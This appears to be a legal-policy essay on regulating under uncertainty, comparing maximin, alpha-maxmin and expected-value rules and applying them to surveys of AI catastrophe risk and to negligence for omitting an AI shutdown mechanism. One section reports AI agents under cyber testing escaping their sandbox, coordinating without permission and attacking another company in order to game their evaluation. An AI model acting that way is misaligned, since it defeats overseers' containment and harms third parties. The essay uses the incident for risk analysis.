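Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under ambiguity and gives least weight to the charge that the argument is trivial. If $1 would remove a possible catastrophe of unknown probability, paying it needs no theory, and Rawls's second condition seems to restrict maximin to cases of that kind. Disputed regulations rarely fit that description. Eliminating every worst case in a pandemic might mean keeping people at home day after day, and strict regulation of genetically modified food might deprive very poor people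 of cheap nutrition. Anyone who wants maximin to govern expensive decisions must abandon the second condition and find a new argument for the rule. The triviality objection therefore seems more damaging than Sunstein's ranking suggests.

The economist Richard Musgrave wrote in 1974 that people choosing a society might well give up part of their guaranteed minimum for the chance of larger gains. Maximin forbids every such trade, however small the sacrifice and however large the gain, so it seems to describe someone with infinite risk aversion. For example, suppose option A has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, while option B has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin recommends B because its worst outcome is slightly better than A's.

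Sunstein replies that the example depends on probabilities that, by assumption, nobody knows. Risk aversion is an attitude to known odds, and Rawls recommended maximin only where the odds are unknown or nearly so. But Sunstein concedes that the objection could work under bounded uncertainty, such as when the probability of a terrible outcome is known to lie between 0.02% and 0.05%. If the outcome is a $10 billion loss and a precaution would prevent it entirely, an agency following maximin should be willing to pay any amount below $10 billion. Maxmin expected utility uses the upper bound, 0.05%, and justifies paying up to $5 million. The objection about infinite risk aversion therefore counts much more against maximin than against maxmin expected utility.

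This reply fails if uncertainty does not exist, as Friedman claimed. Sunstein answers Friedman with the example of an urn of 250 balls in unknown proportions, where drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. A person who agrees to draw has acted as though blue were at least as likely as green, but that choice reveals nothing about the urn's contents. A follower of Savage could accept this point, since Savage never claimed that a person's probabilities would match the contents of an urn.

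Sunstein finds the last objection, that officials almost never face pure uncertainty, the strongest. He largely accepts it, but adds that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them. If he is right, the argument from Rawls applies to few regulations, and most disputes are about what to do when officials can estimate a range of probabilities.

### Farber's weighted rule

Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, tries to keep maximin's focus on disaster while also considering other outcomes. He thinks that American risk assessment often makes the opposite mistake to maximin by ignoring any danger that nobody can quantify. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. Farber objects that regulators should not treat a risk as zero just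 because they do not know its size.

He is particularly concerned with "fat-tailed" distributions, in which extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve. Suppose that each doubling in the size of a disaster makes it a quarter as likely. A disaster about 1,000 times the ordinary size, or ten doublings, is then about a million times less likely. If each doubling makes it a third as likely instead, the same disaster is only about 59,000 times less likely. Extreme events are too rare for the records to show which figure is right, so a modest error in estimating how quickly likelihood falls with size can change the estimated probability of a catastrophe by more than a factor of ten.

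Farber proposes an "α-precautionary principle", which applies alpha-maxmin to regulation by giving the worst-case harm a weight of α and the best-case harm a weight of 1 − α. Officials would have to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be in balancing them. He argues that politicians and the public can understand these questions, whereas technical models conceal experts' value judgments.

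Farber suggests that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major federal regulations for the White House, could set benchmark values for α. Agencies would test how far their conclusions depended on α, and OMB would check any important departure from the benchmark against the administration's policy. He also thinks that evidence about how people handle ambiguity, or officials' own experience over time, might narrow the range of values. The experiments offer little help, because people's attitudes differ widely and Binmore and colleagues found little support for any α except about 0.5. A benchmark would make agencies consistent, but its level would be a political choice.

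For climate change, Farber argues that the choice hardly matters. If the worst case is a loss of $1 trillion, the best case is no loss and α is 0.5, society should be willing to spend $500 billion to avoid the risk. He then makes the official extremely optimistic, with an α of 0.01 and a best case in which warming brings a benefit of $1 trillion. But this time the worst case is the collapse of the world economy, a loss that he puts at $1,000 trillion:

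0.01 × $1,000 trillion − 0.99 × $1 trillion = about $9 trillion.

He cites an estimate of 10¹⁶ dollars for the collapse but uses a figure one-tenth as large. With the cited estimate, the result would be about $99 trillion, more than the world's output in 2008.

These sums are less robust than they look, because α acts as a probability. The formula equals the expected loss for someone who thinks the worst case has probability α and the best case has probability 1 − α. An α of 0.01 therefore treats the end of civilisation as a 1-in-100 event, even though it may sound optimistic. For a catastrophe with a probability of one in a million, it would give the worst case 10,000 times the weight that probability warrants.

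Farber's partial answer is that putting a heavy weight on the worst case makes up for even worse outcomes that the analysis leaves out. Nobody can describe the whole tail, so an analyst picks some plausible worst case and ignores everything beyond it. This is reasonable when the chosen case is a bad flood, but when it is already the end of civilisation, there is much less beyond it to make up for.

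The version of the rule matters too. When Farber introduces alpha-maxmin, he weights the expected harm under each model, for example $1 billion under one and $10 billion under another. In the climate sum he weights the worst outcome itself. Suppose that the most alarming credible model gives a 1% chance of collapse. Counting only that outcome, its expected loss is $10 trillion, and the same optimistic official gets

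0.01 × $10 trillion − 0.99 × $1 trillion = −$0.89 trillion,

which means doing nothing. With an α of 0.5, the result would be a cost of $4.5 trillion, so a less optimistic official would still pay for precautions.

The rule is more useful where a technology could also do a great deal of good. Nanotechnology, the engineering of particles around a billionth of a metre across, might bring better cancer treatments and clean water, but some nanomaterials damage the lungs of mice and the brains of fish. Under maximin, only the damage would count. Farber thinks his principle would probably not justify holding back research, because the possible benefits are so large, but would support safety studies and limits on public exposure until more is known. He concludes that nanomaterials need no more precaution than new chemicals in general. He reaches this conclusion without choosing an α, so the formula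 seems to serve mostly as a reminder to consider both the best and worst cases.

### What avoiding the worst case would cost

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) argues that the maximin rule is generally bad for regulatory policy because it is likely to reduce well-being. He lists four situations in which it might be attractive. In two of them, comparing expected costs and benefits already favours eliminating the worst case, either because it is fairly likely or because it is bad enough to outweigh its low probability. In a third, the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail, which also gives the worst case more weight in an expected-value calculation. Only in the fourth, where nobody can assign probabilities, could maximin guide a decision that the expected-value rule could not.

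For that situation, Sunstein proposes his own test, in which officials consider how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes and what we would lose by following maximin. He notes that officials can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities.

Sunstein's main example is a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring an annual net benefit of $2 billion at best and an annual net loss of $10 million at worst. Nobody can say how likely either outcome is. Maximin would require a ban. Sunstein would reject the ban if a $10 million loss is not serious, since the ban could cost society $2 billion a year. The other rules would also lead to rejecting the ban for almost any input.

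| Rule | Allow the technology | Ban it | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: worst outcome | −$10 million | $0 | Ban |
| Alpha-maxmin on outcomes, α = 0.9 | $191 million | $0 | Allow |
| Minimax regret: largest regret | $10 million | $2 billion | Allow |
| Expected value, if the best case has a 1% chance and the worst case 99% | $10.1 million | $0 | Allow |

If the only two possible outcomes are a gain of $2 billion and a loss of $10 million, allowing the technology is better on average as long as the gain has a probability above 10/2,010, or about 0.5%. Under alpha-maxmin, only an official who gives the worst case a weight (α) above 99.5% would ban it. If the best case is instead a gain of $10 million and the worst a loss of $2 billion, banning the technology looks as sensible as allowing it did before.

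The test requires outcomes that we can compare in size as well as rank, and Sunstein admits that this is not always possible. It also gives little guidance when both the best case and the worst case are enormous. If the technology could bring either a $2 billion gain or a $2 billion loss, the possible loss is a strong reason to avoid it, but doing so could mean giving up the $2 billion gain.

Limited budgets are another problem for maximin. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and an equal number of lesser but still very bad hazards with probabilities from 1% to 90%. It can eliminate any of them at a high cost. Under maximin, it would start with the catastrophes, and removing even one might leave no money to address a hazard with a 90% chance of happening. Sunstein would prefer a rule closer to the one most people choose in experiments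 on distributing income. They raise the average on condition that nobody falls below a decent minimum, rejecting both Rawls's principle and simply raising the average.

He offers no formula for the hardest cases. When an unknown probability of real catastrophe makes waiting imprudent, he thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures, which will help us sleep at night, and if we end up with too many, "well, so be it". This is hard to reconcile with the society of many hazards he describes, where money spent on one precaution is unavailable for the next. His advice makes more sense for one exceptional danger than as a policy for all dangers.

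He names AI as a possible example of such a danger. He writes that some people appear to think it creates an uncertain risk of catastrophe, including human extinction. He asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. He also distrusts the inference that AI will be safe because earlier inventions did not cause such harm. But he warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He thinks prudent regulators should consider both the worst cases and possible "miracles", which offer a small or unknown chance of an immense benefit.

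### Precautions with worst cases of their own

A precaution can also create dangers of unknown probability, and Sunstein counts this among the serious problems with eliminating worst cases. Suppose a government bans AI systems that help biologists design proteins, because someone might use one to engineer a pandemic. The ban might delay a treatment that would have stopped a natural pandemic. Banning the systems and allowing them both have a worst case in which hundreds of millions of people die, and nobody can give either a probability.

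Maximin would then require comparing two imagined death tolls. If they are roughly equal, maximin favors neither option. Under alpha-maxmin, the equal worst cases would cancel out and the choice would depend only on the best cases. Sunstein likewise suggests choosing the option with the better upside when the downsides are about the same. Someone who notices the second danger could therefore switch from supporting the ban to opposing it without learning anything about how likely either danger is. The result of a worst-case argument depends heavily on how hard people have looked for the worst case on each side.

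Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, rejects strong forms of the precautionary principle and holds that uncertainty by itself never justifies precaution. He would still have regulators consider society's aversion to large losses and the value of getting more information before they allow a risky activity, both reasons a Bayesian could accept.

### How agencies deal with unknown probabilities

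In practice an agency may be able to avoid choosing a decision rule. Sunstein's cybersecurity regulation, for example, is justified under every rule because even its lowest benefit, $150 million, exceeds its $100 million cost. The same method, called break-even analysis, can also show that banning a technology would be a mistake. If some use of AI costs society $500 million and its benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion, the benefits exceed the cost wherever they fall in that range.

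Break-even analysis can still help when the range includes figures on both sides of the cost. Suppose the cybersecurity regulation cost $200 million, and let w be the weight on its highest possible benefit, $5 billion, with the rest on $150 million. In millions of dollars, the regulation pays for itself if

150(1 − w) + 5,000w > 200,

which means a w above about 1%. An official who has no idea whether the high figure deserves 10% or 50% may still be confident that it deserves more than 1%.

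Arsenic in drinking water is a harder case. In 2001, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the legal limit from 50 micrograms per litre to 10. If harm is proportional to dose, even small doses cause some deaths. If there is a safe threshold, doses below it cause none. Weisbach also mentions the possibility that a little arsenic is beneficial.

Suppose a stricter limit would cost $200 million a year and the agency values each death avoided at $10 million, so the limit breaks even if it prevents 20 deaths a year. The linear model predicts that it would prevent 60, and the threshold model predicts none. The limit is worthwhile if the linear model deserves a weight above one third, but it is hard to know whether it does. Maxmin expected utility uses only the linear model, which justifies the limit. It would also justify each further reduction until the next one cost more than $10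 million for each death the linear model predicts it would prevent.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB's guide to regulatory analysis, tells agencies to use expected values where they can and to assume that society is risk-neutral unless they explain why not. Where they cannot quantify an important benefit, it recommends break-even analysis. Where studies diverge strongly, agencies may present several plausible scenarios, along with any evidence about which is most likely. They may also consider deferring the decision until better data arrive, although the circular warns that delay has costs too. Sunstein sees a problem with this advice, because an agency that lacks the information to decide will usually also lack the information to tell whether waiting is worthwhile.

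More research does not always help, either. Weisbach describes Alan Sanstad's work on the EPA's electricity model, which represents more than 15,000 power plants. The model still predicted carbon dioxide emissions badly because it missed the shift to natural gas that fracking caused. In another exercise, leading energy models started from the same data, but their estimates of the carbon price needed for a given cut in emissions differed by a factor of five.

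In a 2022 Legal Planet post, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*, Farber called the 2003 guidance vague and drafted a replacement. Under his draft, an agency that could not quantify the likelihood of an outcome would have to say so, explain why the outcome mattered, summarise the credible evidence and give its own evaluation. Low-probability catastrophes would count if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on "pure conjecture". The draft includes alpha-maxmin only as one of several methods agencies might consider, a smaller role than he had given it in 2011.

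In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the 2003 text of Circular A-4 with a much longer version. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version ran to over 90 pages and applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. In January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to revoke it. OMB did so that February and reinstated the 2003 text, which is the current guidance.

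The circular now governs less than it used to. According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, an OMB memo of October 2025 dropped the requirement for regulatory analysis when an agency repeals rules it considers "facially unlawful". In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency said that such figures had conveyed more certainty than was warranted, and that it would still quantify emissions reductions while it considered other techniques.

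Janet McCabe, a former EPA official, objects in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (2026) that this leaves decision-makers with no clear way to compare costs with health benefits. She quotes the executive order that has governed rulemaking since 1993, which directs agencies to consider benefits that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". If the old figures were too precise, the EPA could have published a range, a remedy the 2003 circular already offered. Removing the figures makes it easier to treat the benefits as zero, the error Farber warned about.

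Sometimes Congress has already chosen the decision rule. According to Mondaq, the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set air pollution standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health benefits. An agency bound by such a statute cannot adopt the expected-value rule merely because economists prefer it.

### Picking without a reason

An agency may still lack evidence after trying all these methods. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide whether the flat-tailed horned lizard was threatened under the Endangered Species Act. It had estimated the population by counting droppings, but scientists had discredited that method and no other existed. The agency decided not to list the lizard, and a federal appeals court rejected that decision in *Tucson Herpetological Society v. Salazar* (2009).

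The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule thinks courts should let such choices stand. In Weisbach's account of his argument, the agency had no reason to believe that the lizard population was high, but it had no reason to believe that it was low either. Listing the lizard would therefore have been as arbitrary as acting as though the population were high. Since not listing is also a decision, the agency had a good reason to choose one of the two options, though no good reason to prefer either. Vermeule calls this picking. American courts may overturn "arbitrary" agency decisions, but he argues that a pick is arbitrary only in a statistical sense, not in the legal sense of a decision without support.

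The argument is persuasive up to a point, since failing a test that no decision could pass is a poor reason to overturn a decision. The Supreme Court has shown some sympathy for agencies in this position. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), it upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanent storage would release no radiation from nuclear waste, some of which stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years.

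Picking is a last resort, however, and an agency may have reasons for its choice even when it has no probabilities. Under Sunstein's test, it would compare the two possible mistakes. The agency can later delist a lizard that turns out to be plentiful, but a rare one that it fails to list may die out, which seems to favour listing. But the Endangered Species Act requires the agency to base listing decisions solely on the best available scientific and commercial data, which leaves little room for weighing the consequences of a mistake.

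Courts would also need a way to tell whether an agency really lacks usable evidence or is only claiming to. An agency that dislikes a regulation could declare the evidence worthless and then choose the result it already wanted. A court could at least require the agency to show what evidence it looked for, explain why it could not use what it found, and account for any similar cases in which it chose differently.

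## Estimates of AI catastrophe and why they diverge

A court considering an AI catastrophe would face many differing probabilities, whereas the wildlife agency had no usable count of its lizards. Forecasters and AI experts have published estimates ranging from 1 in a million to 70%. The estimates vary partly because people disagree and partly because different people were asked about different harms by different dates.

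### Three recent surveys

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers over several rounds. The experts came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. For each AI risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", began at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments took no new precautions.

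That level also covers harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars. The definitions published by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, include a global loss of privacy and a lasting authoritarian takeover, and experts had to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. Saeri and colleagues admit that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. The scale also leaves a gap between "severe" financial losses, which stop at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion. Adding up the 24 figures would be a mistake because the risks overlap and catastrophes may be correlated.

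The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, sets a far higher threshold. Its survey of May and June 2026, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, defines a catastrophe as AI killing over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

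AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, conducted its latest survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

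| Survey | Harm | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from AI's dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid (medians) |
| | | 2050 | 1% if slow, 5% if rapid |
| | | 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
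| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) |

The table mixes means and medians, and a minority of very high answers raises the mean above the median. Someone who applies the expected-value rule and gives every expert equal weight would use the mean, so quoting the median would understate the result.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures also depend on how fast AI progresses. Combining them into a single figure would require the probability of each scenario. Panellists had earlier predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario was the closest match. The average for "rapid" was 23%, but this is a forecast of the panel's opinion, not the probability of the scenario. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this result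 as a probability and corrected the wording after criticism.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

Changing only the definition of harm can change an estimate more than tenfold. The institute's experts gave the smaller event a 62% probability by 2050, but gave the deaths of a tenth of humanity by the same date only 1% to 5%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that, to cause extinction, a process that destroyed the world's institutions would still need some way to kill every survivor. The AI Impacts question, however, also includes permanent disempowerment, which could happen without any deaths.

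The large gap between the panels' estimates nearly disappears when their definitions are similar. Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% by 2030 is 20 to 270 times the institute's figures for the same year. But the institute's experts give its smaller event a one in four chance of coming by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying that by the 62% chance that it does happen gives about 15%. The comparison is rough because the smaller event requires only 50 deaths, although both studies also count a $100 billion loss.

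The best evidence of what remains comes from a 2022 tournament in which the institute put identical questions to AI experts and to "superforecasters", people with strong records of forecasting short-range political and economic questions. Rose Hadshar and the institute report these medians.

| Harm caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
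| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The experts' estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 34 times their estimate for 2030. Even for the same date and harm, the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 6 to 200. The gap is largest over the next few years, the period a developer would be asking about.

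Medians also hide differences within each group. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, while another quarter put it at 12% or more. These experts had spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

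The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. According to Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the sceptical group put the risk at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%, a factor of 250. Because the institute chose participants for their disagreement, this gap is weak evidence of how far typical experts differ. The two groups' reasons are more informative. The concerned group considered it significant that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics distrusted such arguments and thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

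Some of the spread comes from each expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers the institute's current panel, this uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions, and disagreement between experts accounted for the other half.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% from a Harvard audience asked nearly the same question that AI Impacts had put to AI researchers, who gave 5% in 2023. People who attend an event about AI risk are presumably more worried than most. Wording can matter as much. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of every occupation being automatable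 only by 2098. Yet when the 2023 survey added a limit of 100 years to its question about extinction, the typical answer stayed at 5%, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. Respondents may already have had this century in mind, or they may not have been calculating very precisely.

Individual estimates also vary widely. The lowest that Hadshar lists is 0.0005% for extinction by 2120. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It also cites an estimate of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in September 2026,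 but the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

A lawyer could instead ask an AI system for an estimate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 models, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence, because the models have probably learned from the published surveys.

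### Whether the numbers have a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these figures should guide public policy. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic through induction, deduction or personal judgment, and that all three fail here.

Induction requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as the drivers an insurer uses to price a policy. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deduction requires a reliable model. Astronomers have one for asteroids, since they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of very large ones. Nobody has a comparable model of the technology and politics that AI catastrophe depends on.

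That leaves judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster's record is nearly useless for deciding whether to trust their judgment about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. If they forecast different sets of events, it would take something like 100 million forecasts each, under one commonly used scoring rule, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better. If both forecast the same events, a rough calculation puts the number at perhaps 100,000, which is still far more than anyone will make.

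They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and worried researchers may be more likely to answer the AI Impacts survey. The journal article on the 2023 survey, whose authors include Korzekwa of AI Impacts, offers some evidence against the second concern, since it found that most groups replied at similar rates. This doesn't rule out that people who were already worried were more likely to reply.

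Supporters of forecasting can point to the 2022 tournament, which rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the danger. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar and the institute add that superforecasters may have scored well because they are a small social group who know each other's views.

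A better reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of a reference class a matter of degree. Hand had no statistics on trucks on frozen lake water either, and he still ranked the danger. Their argument shows that the estimates are poor and that nobody can say which are best, but not that a court should treat the probability as zero. A Bayesian would add that any decision about a precaution implies some view of that probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies. A developer could therefore be expected to consider the forecasts, even if a judge has trouble justifying a verdict with them.

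### Separating ignorance from chance

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to report how much they don't know. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "belief" in a star is 1/6. As many as four could have one, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might reasonably say 1/3, the share of visible sides with a star.

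Lohn writes this as three numbers that add up to one: C for certainty that the event will happen, N for certainty that it won't, and I for ignorance. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and the probability is

C / (C + N).

An expert who says 25% might mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), where the numbers are the belief in catastrophe, the belief against it, and how much remains unknown. This expert is confident about the odds, but 25% also fits (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), which reflects almost total ignorance. Even the groups whose estimates differ by a factor of 250 could have had the same belief in catastrophe, since (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) gives a probability of 0.1% and (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) gives 25%. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much remains unknown. Lohn thinks their stated reasons make this unlikely, but nobody asked them the questions that would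 settle it.

Combining experts' estimates is harder. For example, one expert might be 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20% certain. The last row shows the result of applying Lohn's third method to the same figures.

| What the experts mean by the rest | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 32% | 100% |
| They are certain of no catastrophe | Yager's rule, which counts conflict as ignorance | 3% | 32% |
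| They are certain of no catastrophe | Dempster's rule, which discards conflict and rescales | 4% | 4% |
| They are certain of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules treat each expert as a separate source of evidence, so the judgments of two people who both think catastrophe is unlikely reinforce each other. Logarithmic pooling is for experts who interpret the same evidence, which better describes most AI experts. Lohn admits that getting such varied results from different methods is an important shortcoming, and that his numbers are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable". In court, they would mainly be useful for questioning a witness. A lawyer could ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe before anyone uses the witness's 25% estimate to calculate an expected loss.

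### Pricing written disasters

Lohn assumes that we at least know which catastrophes to ask about. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think the problem is more fundamental than Knight's uncertainty, because no one has yet thought of many possible AI disasters. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and that a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The teams would repeat the exercise, gradually identifying disasters that no one had imagined.

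Their simplest model is one that insurers already use. If N disasters happen in a period and cost Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

When the size of a loss doesn't depend on how often disasters happen, the expected total loss is the expected number of disasters times the average loss. A $10 billion disaster that underwriters expect once in 500 years adds $20 million to the expected annual loss.

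The precedent is American terrorism insurance. In its 2024 data request, the government required insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and it specified the wind speed and direction. This shows that insurers can estimate L for an event that has never happened. But the request told them to assume that the bomb had gone off, so they did not have to estimate P, which is the harder half of the proposal.

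Cabantous and colleagues found that insurers charge extra for ambiguity, so underwriters' prices would need adjusting too. A vivid scenario can also seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues hope that careful pricing will restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency. The method's clearest benefit is the list, which would show what a developer could have foreseen.

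### Evidence from the Hugging Face attack

All three recent surveys closed before July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, summarised in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and get around it.

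Experts used to argue about whether AI agents would leave a test environment, cooperate without permission and break into someone else's system. Agents have now done so at least once, outside any simulation. Lohn describes how experiments of this kind gradually replace ignorance with measurable probabilities. A count of comparable tests would let researchers begin to estimate how often agents escape, though the 700 agents would not count as 700 independent observations, because they influenced each other.

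The incident is not enough to estimate the frequency of catastrophe. Suppose catastrophe requires an escape followed by a series of further failures, and experts' estimates of the chance of those failures, given an escape, range from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. If the incident raises everyone's estimate of an escape from 10% to nearly 100%, every estimate of catastrophe rises nearly tenfold, but the highest is still 10,000 times the lowest. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids because they know how size and frequency are related, but nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe.

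### A range without firm ends

None of this is risk in Knight's sense. Bounded uncertainty fairly describes harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $100 billion, where experts put the probability by 2050 at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and the general public at 35%. For the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or extinction, the estimates cover several orders of magnitude. Bounded uncertainty also requires us to know that the probability lies within the range, and the highest and lowest answers to a survey don't establish that. Uncertainty about the largest harms is therefore wider than Sunstein's bounded kind, and it becomes ignorance where nobody has imagined the disaster. A judge can still choose bounds, but would be responsible for that choice.

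The surveys also collect estimates of the total probability of an AI catastrophe, whereas breach depends on how much one developer's precaution would reduce that probability. Saeri and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they asked the same experts to suppose that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The average estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 percentage points, to 12%. But they didn't specify the efforts, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

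Even if the 10-point reduction were exact, it would be the combined effect of everyone's precautions. Suppose one developer could have achieved a tenth of that reduction, and the precaution it omitted would have contributed a hundredth of its share. The precaution would then have lowered the probability by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. For a $100 billion loss, that is $10 million of expected harm. The tenth and the hundredth are invented, and no survey has asked experts to estimate either.

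## Whether omitting an AI precaution is a breach under each rule

The surveys lack the necessary estimates, so this example uses invented ones. A developer releases an AI system without a remote shutdown mechanism, and the system later causes a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The mechanism would have blocked one route to such a catastrophe but not others. Three experts disagree about how likely that route was at the time of release, and therefore about how much the mechanism would have reduced the probability of catastrophe.

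| Expert | Probability reduction | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 10 million | $100,000 |
| Middle | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |
| High | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion |

The court has no reason to believe one expert over the others, and it values every dollar equally. The mechanism doesn't change the likelihood of the other routes, so we can leave them out for now.

### The highest cost that each rule would require

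If the court heard only one expert, the developer would be in breach whenever the mechanism cost less than that expert's expected saving. With three experts, the cost below which the developer is in breach depends on how the court combines their expected savings. It is about $337 million under the ordinary average and $10 million under either the median or the geometric mean.

Under maxmin expected utility, the court compares the worst expected result of each choice. Omitting the mechanism has a worst-case expected loss of $1 billion, and buying it costs B whichever expert is right. The court therefore requires any mechanism that costs less than $1 billion.

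For minimax regret, let B be in millions of dollars. If the low expert is right, buying the mechanism wastes B − 0.1. If the high expert is right, omitting it gives up 1,000 − B. These are equal when

B − 0.1 = 1,000 − B,

which puts the limit at about $500 million.

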